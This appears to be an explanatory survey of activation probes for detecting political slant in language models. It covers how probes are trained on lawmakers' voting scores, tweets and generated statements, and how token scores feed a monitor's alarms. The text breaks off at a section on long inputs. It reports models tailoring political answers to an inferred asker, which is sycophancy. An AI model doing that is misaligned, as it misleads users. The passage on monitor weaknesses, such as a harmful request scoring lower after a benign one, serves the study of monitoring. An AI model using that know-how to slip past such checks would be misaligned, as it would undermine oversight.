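# Activation probes for monitoring political and ideological features in language models

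## Activations, linear probes and political scales

An activation probe is a small statistical model that estimates a property of a text, such as its sentiment or political slant, from the intermediate numbers a neural network computes while processing it. The probe leaves the network unchanged. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, fitted probes for grammar, geography, dates, truthfulness and many other properties before they turned to politics. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) believed their paper, *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, was the first to study whether language models represent political perspective in a form that a probe this simple can detect. They worked with three open models of about 7 billion parameters and with the members of one US Congress.

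### From a token to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers learned in training. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each token and updates at each layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added to it. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

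Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from its attention heads, parallel units that move information between tokens. For the final "the", one head might bring over information from "senator" and another from "voted". A head works with a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and the layer maps the result back to full length and adds it to the stream. The second addition comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps:

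new vector = old vector + head outputs + MLP output

After the last layer, the model computes the dot product u · r of the final vector r with a stored vector u for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(u · r), so "bill" is a likely next token if its vector points in much the same direction as r. The model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

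An activation is the list of numbers that a language model computes at one chosen point for one token. A researcher can record the residual stream after layer 15, which includes the contributions of all the layers up to that point, or the output of a single attention head, which includes only that head's contribution. The chat version of Llama-2-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so a researcher can attach a probe to any of 1,024 heads.

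### Linear probes

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the field, traces probing to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The word "probe" in this sense comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which attached a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks. Alain and Bengio trained the classifiers separately so that measuring could not influence the network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

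In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Alain and Bengio's probes misclassified 99% of images at the input and 31% at the last block of layers. No layer can add information about the picture that the input lacked, but Alain and Bengio explain that the deeper layers put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. They compare this to a photograph of a lion and the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person can readily recognize the lion only in the photograph. They also found that an untrained network with random weights cut the probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, so a good probe result doesn't prove that training taught the network anything about the property being probed.

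A linear probe computes its score by a weighted sum:

score = weights · activation (plus, in many versions, a constant)

For example, suppose activations have only three numbers, and a probe with weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) is fitted so that negative scores mean liberal and positive scores mean conservative. The activation (1.2, 0.5, −1.0) scores 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4, on the conservative side. A second activation, (−0.8, 1.0, 2.0), scores −0.4 − 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.4, on the liberal side.

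The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score depends only on how far an activation lies along that direction. Two quite different internal states get the same score if they differ only at right angles to it. For example, if the first activation changes to (1.4, 1.0, −1.0), the sum is 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.1, which is again 0.4. Activations in a real model have thousands of numbers instead of three, so the score doesn't reflect nearly all the ways in which they can differ.

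### The linear representation hypothesis

A weighted sum of activations may be enough to detect a feature partly because of the model's architecture. Elhage and colleagues point out that each layer takes its input from the residual stream by a linear projection, the same kind of operation that a probe performs. The linear representation hypothesis is the broader conjecture that networks represent features as directions in activation space. An early example is that in some word embeddings the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman".

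Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are represented as directions, from a weak version, in which only some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For example, language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction cannot capture. The weak version cannot be refuted this way, because its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature is not one of the linear ones. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that a claim of linearity should specify the model, the location in the model, the feature and the data.

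A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. One survey describes probes trained on a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Their accuracy was 62 to 75% when distinguishing black pieces from white, but reached 99% when distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's. A political probe could have the same problem if the axis that suits a political scientist differs from the one along which the model sorts text.

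Kim and colleagues adopt a working version of the hypothesis, in which a concept is linear if linear probes predict it accurately and more flexible, non-linear probes do no better. This criterion shows only whether the information is present in a simple form, not whether the model uses it to produce its output. Belinkov counts the gap between presence and use among the main limits of probing.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts, each consisting of a person's name and the words "was born in 19", and fitted probes to predict the birth year from the residual stream at layer 8. They fitted one probe by ordinary least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise squared error, and others by ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. To test each probe's direction, they took a prompt about someone born in, say, the 1920s and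 replaced the part of the activation along that direction with the corresponding part for someone born in the 1980s. If the model relies on that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s.

Intervening along the best ridge direction reduced the mean squared distance from the target decade from 13.7 to 7.1, while intervening along the least-squares direction left it at 13.7. Yet the least-squares probe had fitted the birth years more closely, with a squared error of 0.07 compared with 0.25 for the ridge probe, on a scale where always guessing the average gives 1. Some of that closer fit is surely overfitting, since the probe had 4,096 weights and its error was measured on the same 8,000 examples used to fit them.

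The mathematics behind the failure is short. Along any one principal axis of the activations (the axes along which they vary independently), the fitted weight is

weight = covariance with the label ÷ (variance of the activation + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ the strength of the ridge penalty. Least squares sets λ to zero. If the activations hardly vary along some axis, the divisor is then close to zero, and a tiny accidental covariance turns into a huge weight. The probe's direction fills up with axes that have no effect on the output. A positive λ prevents this, though Emneby and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee a direction the model uses.

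The same mismatch appears for features other than birth years. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found that probes could accurately read the count from some final-layer tokens that had no causal influence on the answer. Some middle-layer tokens did influence the answer, but probes could read the count from them only weakly. In language models, an earlier method called amnesic probing removes the information a probe has found and tests how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), this method showed that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters for the task.

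Sparse autoencoders are another way to find directions, and they need no labels. They are networks that learn to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for, typically from the texts that activate it. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet; increasing it made the model write more about the bridge. However, *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which these features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines at detecting concepts chosen in advance.

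### What "political feature" can mean

Kim and colleagues call "political perspective" an ambiguous term, and "political feature" can refer to at least four different things. Suppose a user mentions his pickup truck and then asks a model for an essay on gun control. The topic is gun control whichever side the essay takes, and that side is the slant. The model's own position is what it would tend to favour if nobody specified a viewpoint, and it may differ from the slant because a model can write a speech for either party on request. The fourth is the politics that the model attributes to the user, perhaps because he mentioned the truck.

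Ideology is hard to separate from topic because the word patterns that signal them overlap, as Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026) note in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*. They also distinguish ideology, a stable system of ideas that applies across issues, from stance, a position towards a particular target such as a border policy. A text's conservative stance on one bill may therefore be weak evidence of its author's ideology.

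Language models can infer a user's politics without any explicit cue. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that two models could reliably identify the political alignment of forum users even from posts that were not openly political, and that pooling predictions from several posts improved accuracy. Such inferences can then shift the models' answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six frontier models standard political questionnaires and varied only the asker's stated identity. Across 30,990 responses, the models moved to the right for a right-leaning asker eight times as far as they moved to the left for a progressive one. When asked which answer an unidentified asker expected, the models picked the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time. A left-leaning questionnaire result may therefore partly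 reflect what the model infers about the asker.

A probe trained on labelled text may be detecting the model's own position or a view the model is portraying. If the label is a senator's voting record and the prompt asks for a statement by that senator, the probe learns to identify whose view the model is portraying. Claiming that the same direction also represents the model's own position requires a further argument.

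### Placing people on a left-right scale

To train a probe that measures how far left or right something is, researchers need numerical scores. For American politicians, these usually come from DW-NOMINATE, a procedure that Voteview's *About the project* traces to the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal in the 1980s. It calculates the scores from yea and nay votes in Congress. Voteview compares the result to a road map, with legislators who vote alike placed close together.

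The theory behind the map gives every legislator an ideal point, the outcome he or she likes best. Everson, Valelly and colleagues (2016), in *NOMINATE and American Political Development*, explain it with defence spending: a legislator who wants $300 billion is less happy with $250 billion and less happy still with $200 billion, and the same holds in the other direction. Each vote offers two outcomes, one for yea and one for nay. On a single dimension the model puts the probability of a yea at

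P(yea) = Φ(β · [exp(−½w²d²) − exp(−½w²e²)])

where d is the legislator's distance from the yea outcome, e the distance from the nay outcome, β and w are constants, and Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. At equal distances the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. The closer the yea outcome is relative to the nay, the nearer the probability comes to 1. It never quite gets there, which leaves room for mistakes and for favours.

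Researchers cannot observe ideal points or the positions of outcomes directly, so they estimate both from recorded votes. Everson and colleagues show that with three legislators and two votes, one can do this by hand, moving the legislators along a line until each is near the outcomes he or she voted for. For Congress, a computer uses maximum likelihood to find the positions that make the recorded votes most probable. It excludes only votes where the minority was below 2.5%. The first and most important dimension usually runs from liberal (−1) to conservative (1). A second has captured splits within the parties over issues such as slavery and civil rights. Some political scientists find it implausible that one or two dimensions are enough, though the scores agree closely with those from rival methods.

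The scores summarize votes, which reflect more than ideology. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?*, from the documentation of a software package that computes the scores, lists party pressure and constituents' demands as other influences. It also notes that more formal research often uses an older and more neutral term, "ideal point". The method does not account for protest votes, so it can misplace a legislator who opposes a bill for not going far enough. When the parties disagree on many issues at once, the first dimension combines those disagreements.

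### Comparing scores with labels

Political probing studies often report a Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical order, −1 for reversed order and about 0 for no relation. If a probe ranks five lawmakers correctly except for swapping two neighbours, the correlation is 0.9. Because only order counts, a probe can give all the moderates nearly the same score without lowering the correlation, as long as it keeps them in sequence.

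When two parties are well separated, a probe can score high on this measure by detecting party alone. If the parties are equal in size and do not overlap on the scale, a probe that gives every Democrat one score and every Republican another would reach a Spearman correlation of about 0.87. A high correlation across a whole Congress is therefore weak evidence that a probe captures degrees of ideology. How well the probe orders members within each party is a better test.

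For yes-or-no labels, the common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, three conservative and two liberal texts make six pairs, and if the conservative text scores higher in five of them, the AUC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC does not depend on a particular threshold, so an operator cannot use it to predict how many false alarms the chosen threshold will produce.

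### Why look inside the model

Researchers usually measure politics in language models by asking questions and scoring the replies, which covers only the answers those questions elicit. Kim and colleagues point to evidence that multiple-choice formats can miss leanings that appear only in open-ended writing, and in the experiment with stated identities, the replies changed depending on who seemed to be asking. A model produces activations for every token it processes, including in conversations where nobody has asked a political question, so anyone with access to its internals can score them without asking it anything.

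## How a probe is trained to read political position

Researchers train a probe by fitting its weights to examples whose political position they already know. They choose labels and texts, run the texts through the model while recording its activations, fit the weights, pick a layer or an attention head to read from, and test the probe on examples not used in the fitting. Two studies describe these steps in detail and differ at nearly every one. Kim and colleagues fitted probes to lawmakers' names and voting scores, while Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used nearly 200,000 tweets by members of Congress.

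### Names and voting scores

Kim and colleagues used DW-NOMINATE scores on the first, liberal–conservative dimension as labels. Their 552 examples cover everyone associated with the 116th Congress (2019–2021): 449 people from the House (including six non-voting delegates and eight people from seat changes), 102 from the Senate, and the president. They picked this Congress because it ended before September 2022, the cutoff for Llama 2's training data.

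The researchers write one prompt for each lawmaker. The user's part reads "Generate a statement by [NAME], a politician in the United States", and the reply already begins with "In 2019, [NAME] said that". The researchers record what every attention head computes at the end of this prompt, before the model generates any of the statement. Because only the name differs between prompts, a probe can succeed only if the model connects the name with something from its training data.

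The probe could be detecting the DW-NOMINATE score itself. These scores are public, and Kim and colleagues think the training data probably includes them, so they later tested the same probes on essays and on prompts that name news outlets.

The researchers fitted a separate probe to each of Llama-2-7b-chat's 1,024 attention heads, using the 128 numbers that the head puts out.

### Fitting the weights

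With x for a head's activation and θ for the probe's weights, ridge regression minimises

Σ (y − θ · x)² + λ‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the lawmakers. For each lawmaker, y is the DW-NOMINATE score and θ · x is the probe's prediction of that score. The second term penalizes large weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

With a single weight, the solution is Σxy ÷ (Σx² + λ). Suppose three lawmakers have activations of −1, 0.5 and 1 and scores of −0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Without a penalty, the weight is 0.95 ÷ 2.25, or about 0.42. With λ = 1, it falls to 0.95 ÷ 3.25, or about 0.29, so every prediction moves towards zero but the lawmakers stay in the same order. With 128 weights, the order can change because the penalty shrinks some weights more than others.

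Kim and colleagues needed some penalty because each fit estimated 128 weights from only 276 lawmakers. They tried seven values of λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. For Llama-2's best head, the correlation on held-out lawmakers was 0.818 without a penalty, 0.854 at λ = 1 and 0.843 at λ = 1,000. They chose λ = 1 for all three models.

Except when there was no penalty, the choice of λ made little difference to accuracy. The correlation stayed between 0.83 and 0.86 as λ grew from 0.001 to 1,000, so it is little help in choosing among the resulting directions. The choice may matter more for what the direction does inside the model, as it did in the birth-year experiment by Emneby and colleagues.

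### Testing on held-out lawmakers

Kim and colleagues tested the probes with 2-fold cross-validation. They split the lawmakers at random into two halves, fitted each probe on one half and used it to predict the scores of the other. They then swapped the halves, so that each lawmaker's score was predicted by a probe fitted without that lawmaker's data, and averaged the two Spearman correlations.

Many heads in layers 10 to 20 reached correlations of around 0.8. The best was head 18 in layer 15 for Llama-2, head 3 in layer 16 for Mistral and head 8 in layer 24 for Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the correlation by 0.01 to 0.02. Using more heads did not help. With 512, Llama-2's correlation fell back to 0.848 because the weaker heads made the averaged predictions less accurate.

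| Spearman correlation on held-out lawmakers | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b-instruct | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Best non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Best head, labels shuffled | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| Best head, sine of the labels | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.558 |
| Best head, cube of the labels | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.860 |

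The correlations for single heads and for averages are all close to the 0.87 that a probe could reach by reading party alone.

The reported scores are also slightly too high because the same held-out predictions were used both to pick the best heads and to measure their accuracy. A head that did well by luck was therefore more likely to be selected. The effect is probably small, since Llama-2's tenth-best head still reached 0.837. A stricter design would set aside a third group of lawmakers and test on it only once, after choosing the penalty and the heads.

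Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama-2, so the three models do not provide three independent tests. Four of the ten most predictive heads are the same in both models. Two sets of ten heads drawn at random from 1,024 would share 0.1 heads on average, so the overlap suggests that these heads already predicted political position before the two models' training diverged. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-2b, a smaller model from outside the Llama family, and again found predictive heads in the middle layers.

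### Could the probes have fitted anything?

A thousand probes with 128 weights each might find a pattern in any set of labels. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores so that each lawmaker received someone else's, and the correlation dropped to about 0.15. Chance alone would produce roughly this value. With 276 lawmakers in each test half, the correlation of a probe with no predictive power typically differs from zero by about 0.06, or 0.04 after averaging the two halves, and the highest of 1,024 such correlations would be about 0.14.

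The researchers then replaced each score y with sin(10y), so the labels rise and fall along the scale. Lawmakers with similar scores can now have very different labels, and a probe that captures only the order from liberal to conservative should do badly. The correlation fell to about 0.55. It probably stayed well above 0.15 because the new labels still separate many liberals from many conservatives. For example, a score of −0.4 becomes 0.76, and a score of 0.5 becomes −0.96.

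Cubing the scores leaves the order of the lawmakers unchanged, so the rank correlation barely changed. R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for, fell from 0.82 to 0.61 in Llama-2. The drop may mean that the activations match the spacing of the original scale better than that of the cubed one, but a probe that read only party would show a drop too. For example, if one party has a lawmaker at −0.4 and the other has lawmakers at 0.4 and 0.8, the gap between the parties is 0.8 and the gap within the second party is 0.4. Cubing shrinks the first gap to 0.13 and widens the second to 0.45, so party membership accounts for far less of the variation.

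As a last check, Kim and colleagues fitted small neural networks with one hidden layer to the same activations. These did slightly better than the linear probes in Vicuna, slightly worse in Mistral and about the same in Llama-2. Political position therefore met their working definition of linearity. But there were so few lawmakers in the data that a more flexible probe had little chance of finding a more complicated pattern.

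### From names to tweets

Tam objects to vote scores as training labels because a language model produces text, and vote scores contain no information about how partisans talk. She uses 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, and labels each tweet with its author's party.

She ran the tweets through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, and recorded the residual stream at every layer instead of the output of individual attention heads. The activations for all tokens came to about 6.6 terabytes. She kept only the vector at the last token of each tweet for the probes, since attention can bring information from the whole tweet to that position.

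As the label has only two values, she used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

P(Republican) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s)), with s = w · x + b

A score s of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 that the author is a Republican, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. In its basic form, fitting minimises the average of −log(probability of the true party). If a tweet's activation scores 2, the tweet adds 0.13 to the loss when its author is a Republican, but 2.13 when its author is a Democrat, because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

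The label used in training determines what a probe's score means. A ridge probe fitted to DW-NOMINATE scores is trained to predict a position on a scale, so 0.8 should indicate someone more conservative than 0.4. A logistic probe fitted to party is trained only to separate two groups, and a high score means that a text is easy to recognise as Republican. A routine attack on a Democratic spending bill may well score higher than a radical proposal in unusual words.

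The cross-validated AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in layers 0 to 4. It rose through layers 5 to 13, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and then increased slowly to 0.945 over the remaining layers. The low early values are weak evidence of how partisan the tweets' words are, because in the first layers the vector at the last token mainly contains information about that token, which may be a full stop or part of a link. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on word counts would show how much the model's processing adds to the vocabulary itself.

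Tam reports two AUCs for the probe at layer 18, the layer she went on to use. The figure in the paper's abstract is 0.945, while five-fold cross-validation, which scores the probe only on tweets it was not fitted on, gives 0.935. The cross-validated figure is the better estimate for new tweets. The gap is narrow because each fit had about 152,000 tweets for 4,096 weights, or 37 tweets per weight, compared with about two lawmakers per weight in the earlier study.

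When Tam asked the model for the party behind each tweet, it was right 64.4% of the time, while the probe reached an AUC of 0.945. She concludes that the model encodes much more partisan information than it reports. As she notes, part of the difference comes from the measures. Random guesses on tweets without political content are wrong about half the time, which lowers accuracy, while AUC only compares rankings. The probe also learned from many thousands of labelled tweets, and the prompt supplied none. It is therefore hard to tell from these two figures how much partisan information the model encodes but leaves out of its answers.

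### Why the difference of averages does worse

A simpler way to obtain a direction is to average the activations of all Republican tweets and subtract the average for all Democratic ones. At layer 18 this direction reached an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes the gap as a sign that the partisan representation has several dimensions.

However, the successful probe is itself a single direction, so the gap could also arise when the political signal is one-dimensional but other properties of the tweets interfere with it. Suppose one number in the activation rises when a tweet is Republican and also when it is angry, and a second number rises only with anger. If both parties are equally angry, the averages differ only in the first number, so the difference of averages uses that number alone, and anger distorts the result. Logistic regression can subtract the second number from the first to cancel the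 anger. Real activations have thousands of numbers that vary together, so there is much more to cancel.

### The same authors in training and test

Tam describes five-fold cross-validation but does not report keeping all of a member's tweets in the same fold. If Tam assigned tweets to folds at random, each probe was trained on about four fifths of every member's tweets and tested on the rest.

Her example of a tweet without partisan content shows the problem. Every December, Senator Rand Paul releases a "Festivus" report and wishes his followers a happy Festivus. Nothing in the greeting is Republican. But if the training set includes his greetings from other years, the probe can learn to associate Festivus with the Republican label and classify this year's greeting correctly. It can do the same with a favorite hashtag, a newsletter title or a habit of punctuation.

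If tweets were assigned to folds at random, the 0.935 figure measures how well the probe classifies new tweets by politicians whose other tweets were in its training data. The figure could be lower for politicians who were not in the training data, and the paper gives no basis for estimating by how much. Because the dataset lists each author's account name, anyone with the data can check this by keeping all of an account's tweets in the same fold and refitting the probes. The test matters for monitoring because a language model writing an essay is not one of the several hundred authors, so cues that identify those authors are useless or misleading.

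Using one prompt per lawmaker avoids this leak because the probe is fitted without any data from the held-out lawmakers. The design is still limited because all 552 lawmakers appear in the language model's training data.

Tam also reports that from layer 14 on, the directions fitted in different folds nearly coincide, with cosine similarities close to or above 0.90 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). Some of this similarity arises because any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their tweets.

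### What the direction is made of

To see which features the partisan direction combines, Tam trained sparse autoencoders with a dictionary of 32,768 features on the same activations. At first, the average activation used more than 27,000 features, which made the result no easier to interpret than the raw activations. She then limited each activation to 64 features. A probe using only those features reached an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, compared with 0.935 for a probe on the raw activations, and both reached about 0.94 at the final layer.

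Among the ten features with the largest weights at layer 18, five respond almost exclusively to tweets from one party. The thirty tweets that activate one of these features most strongly are all Republican and attack the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. For another feature, the top thirty are all Democratic and concern voting rights and democracy. A different feature responds to combative language from either party, and its top thirty tweets are split sixteen to fourteen between the parties.

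The probe's single score therefore sums many talking points from a particular period, and these can become outdated quickly. For example, the party that is "anti-administration" changes whenever the other party takes the White House.

### Choosing where to read

Kim and colleagues chose the attention heads that predicted the scores best on held-out data. Tam found that the last layer was the most accurate, but she also wanted to change the model's output, and no later layers could process a change made there. Layer 14 seemed too early because the representation had only just become stable, so she chose layer 18 as a compromise. Someone who only wants to read the score could use a later layer and gain about 0.01 in AUC.

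Studies disagree somewhat on which layers contain the heads that best predict political position. Nine of Llama-2's ten best heads lie in layers 14 to 18. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) probed the heads of Llama-3.1-8B and found the most accurate one, at 0.90, in layer 30. Accuracies also exceeded 0.80 in layers 11, 13 and 26 to 31. The paper presents this as agreement with the earlier result, but layer 30 is near the end of the 32-layer network, not the middle. Vicuna's best heads are also spread widely, from layer 14 to 29.

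Probe accuracy varies more smoothly across layers of the residual stream than across attention heads. Political information that an early layer adds to the stream tends to remain there, so accuracy levels off, while neighbouring heads in the same layer can differ sharply. Researchers therefore have to choose the probe's location again for every model, and a search over a thousand heads needs a cleaner held-out test than a search over 32 layers.

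### Statements written to order

Labels based on votes or party membership describe a politician, and researchers apply them to the politician's name or tweets. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, instead generated texts to fit the labels. They collected 970 news headlines on 17 topics and had GPT-4o comment on each from opposing points of view, which produced about 10,000 statements. For a headline about soaring stock prices and gloomy households, both comments start from the disconnect between markets and households. The left-leaning one calls for stronger government intervention so that growth improves people's lives, and the right-leaning one turns to the effects of government policies.

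This solves two problems with the tweets. Every statement takes a side, so the data contains no apolitical text such as holiday greetings. Both sides also respond to the same headlines, so a probe cannot reliably tell them apart by subject alone. However, the labels mark what GPT-4o wrote when told to support "equality" or "market". The probe may therefore learn GPT-4o's stock phrases for each side, which are likely to be more uniform than real politicians' language.

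Hu and colleagues fitted logistic probes in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. At each model's best layer, average accuracy on held-out statements ranged from 0.92 to 0.96. They also tried two simpler methods. Accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 with the difference of averages, and using the main axis of variation among the differences between paired statements was no better than guessing in some models. The comparison is a little unfair to these methods because they always use zero as the cutoff for a statement's projection, while a logistic probe learns a constant that sets the best cutoff. But the difference of averages also did clearly worse than the logistic probe on the tweets, where the measure was AUC, which does not depend on a cutoff.

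For detection, Hu and colleagues append the words "The leaning is" to each statement and read the activation at the end of the phrase, when the model is about to name the statement's leaning. When they compared several versions of the prompt, adding this phrase improved the results most. Ordinary conversations don't include such a cue, so a probe trained with it may be less accurate when used to monitor them.

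Of the three kinds of label, only votes can train a probe to measure degrees of conservatism. Tweets come closest to real political language, but many have labels unrelated to their content. Statements written to order isolate political slant best, but are the least like what people write unprompted. The performance figures do not show which kind of label is best, because a Spearman correlation of 0.85, an AUC of 0.935 and an accuracy of 0.96 measure different things on different material.

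### One axis or several

All the probes so far that use votes or party affiliation place each text on a single left-right line. A statement that calls for lower taxes and fewer limits on abortion is right-wing on economics and left-wing on civil liberties, but a single score may put it in the centre, next to a statement by someone with moderate views on both.

Hu and colleagues divide politics into four dimensions taken from an online quiz called 8values. From left to right, the economic dimension runs from equality to market, the diplomatic from globe to nation, the civil from liberty to authority, and the societal from progress to tradition. Each dimension has its own statements and probe, so a text can receive four scores. In Llama3-8B, accuracy was 0.99 for the economic and diplomatic probes, 0.97 for the societal probe and 0.92 for the civil probe. The civil probe was the least accurate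 in all eight models.

Hu and colleagues argue that a single axis also mixes up left and right inside the model. At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing concept, had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one, plausibly because both involve government action. At layer 28 the similarity was −0.17. Hu and colleagues credit their framework with separating the concepts, but they used the same method and statements at both layers. The difference therefore suggests that the directions change with depth, and that reading such concepts from an early layer is risky. The directions were also found with the principal-axis method, which was the weakest of the three at detection.

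A probe with a single left–right axis also did fairly well on statements like those used for training. On new statements, it lost accuracy while the four specialised probes kept theirs. The new statements came from the 8values quiz and a bias-rating page at AllSides, the site that had supplied the headlines. The four dimensions also came from the quiz, so the test partly measures how well the probes handle new wording within a scheme that already suits them. Statements that political scientists had coded under a different scheme would be a harder test.

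Using four probes also requires deciding which scores to use for each text. In one of the comparisons, each probe scored only statements that had already been sorted into its dimension. With unsorted text, an operator must either classify the topic first or look at all four scores and decide what to do when, for example, the economic score leans right and the civil score leans left.

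## Scoring text as it is generated and deciding when to raise an alarm

After a probe is fitted, its weights stay fixed, and a monitor can use them to score text as the model generates it. For each token, the monitor copies the residual stream vector that the model already computes at the probe's layer and takes its dot product with the weights. It combines this score with those of earlier tokens and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold. The alarm may stop the answer, send it to a more careful check or only log it.

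A probe adds very little arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 8B, a dot product with the residual stream takes 4,096 multiplications, while the model performs about 8 billion per token, roughly one for each parameter. A probe on one of Llama-2's attention heads needs only 128. However, the operator needs access to the activations, which people who use a company's model over the internet usually do not have.

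The score for a token depends only on that token and the text before it, because attention in these models does not use later tokens. A monitor can therefore react mid-sentence, but it cannot account for a qualification in the next sentence.

### Colouring an essay token by token

Kim and colleagues had Mistral-7b-instruct write essays on issues such as immigration and abortion, and scored each generated token with the probe for one attention head in layer 16. They coloured tokens blue where the score was liberal and red where it was conservative. In the immigration essay, the benefits that supporters see were blue and the problems that opponents fear were red. The abortion essay was blue where it described a woman's right to decide about her own body and red where it described abortion as ending a human life.

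The researchers fitted the probe to the last token before the lawmaker's statement in each prompt, then applied it to tokens the model had generated. A probe that had only memorised the scores of particular names would have produced meaningless colours, so the result suggests that the direction captures something more general. But Kim and colleagues judged the colours by eye and left a more systematic evaluation to later work. Someone who already knows which sentence is liberal will easily notice the blue tokens in it. A stronger test would have readers label the sentences without seeing the colours, then count how often the labels and scores agree.

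Both essays present each side in turn, and the token colours change with the view the model is describing. An alarm triggered by any strongly coloured token would therefore go off for a balanced essay.

Scores for single tokens are also noisy. Kim and colleagues gave their three models neutrally worded requests about many policy issues and recorded the token scores, which averaged 0.054 in Llama-2 (standard deviation 0.349) and 0.143 in Mistral (standard deviation 0.649). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 10% of Llama-2's tokens and 29% of Mistral's are above 0.5, a clearly conservative position on the lawmakers' scale. A monitor that flagged every token above 0.5 would raise several alarms in almost every essay, and nearly three times as many for Mistral as for Llama-2.

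### Combining the token scores

To score a whole answer, a monitor has to combine hundreds of token scores into one number. Suppose two texts have ten tokens each. In text A, the third token scores 0.8 and the rest score 0. In text B, the fourth, fifth and sixth tokens each score 0.6 and the rest score 0.

| Rule | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Highest token | 0.80 | 0.60 |
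| Last token | 0 | 0 |
| Highest average of three neighbouring tokens | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Highest value of a moving average | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The moving average in the last row is exponential. With s for the newest token's score, the program updates it by

new average = α · s + (1 − α) · old average

With α = 0.5, as in the table, each token counts half as much as the one after it. Using the highest token score ranks text A first because of one word, while the two rules that average over neighbouring tokens rank text B higher because of its sustained passage.

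A probe can also learn how much each token should count. An attention probe has two weight vectors, v and q, and computes

score = Σ exp(q · x) (v · x) ÷ Σ exp(q · x)

where x is a token's activation and the sums run over all tokens. The product v · x is the token's score, as in an ordinary linear probe, and exp(q · x) is its weight in the average. If q · x is 2 for one token and 0 for another, the first counts about seven times as much.

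The best evidence on these rules comes from safety monitors, which don't look for political features. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried six rules on Llama-3.3-70B to find conversations in which the model's output could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health.

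The attention probe, the plain mean and a mean weighted toward high-scoring tokens did best, with only small differences between them. Using only the last token consistently did badly. McKenzie and colleagues think that the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole text, which the maximum and the last token mostly leave out. This result is a reason for caution in political monitoring, because Tam fitted her probe to the last token of each tweet. If an answer ends with an offer of further help, a score taken there may have little to do with the politics of the preceding paragraphs.

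A single word could cause even the attention probe to make an error. It classified a harmless question about leaving a building by the emergency exit as high-stakes until the researchers deleted the word "emergency". By contrast, a request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a travel itinerary.

### Long inputs

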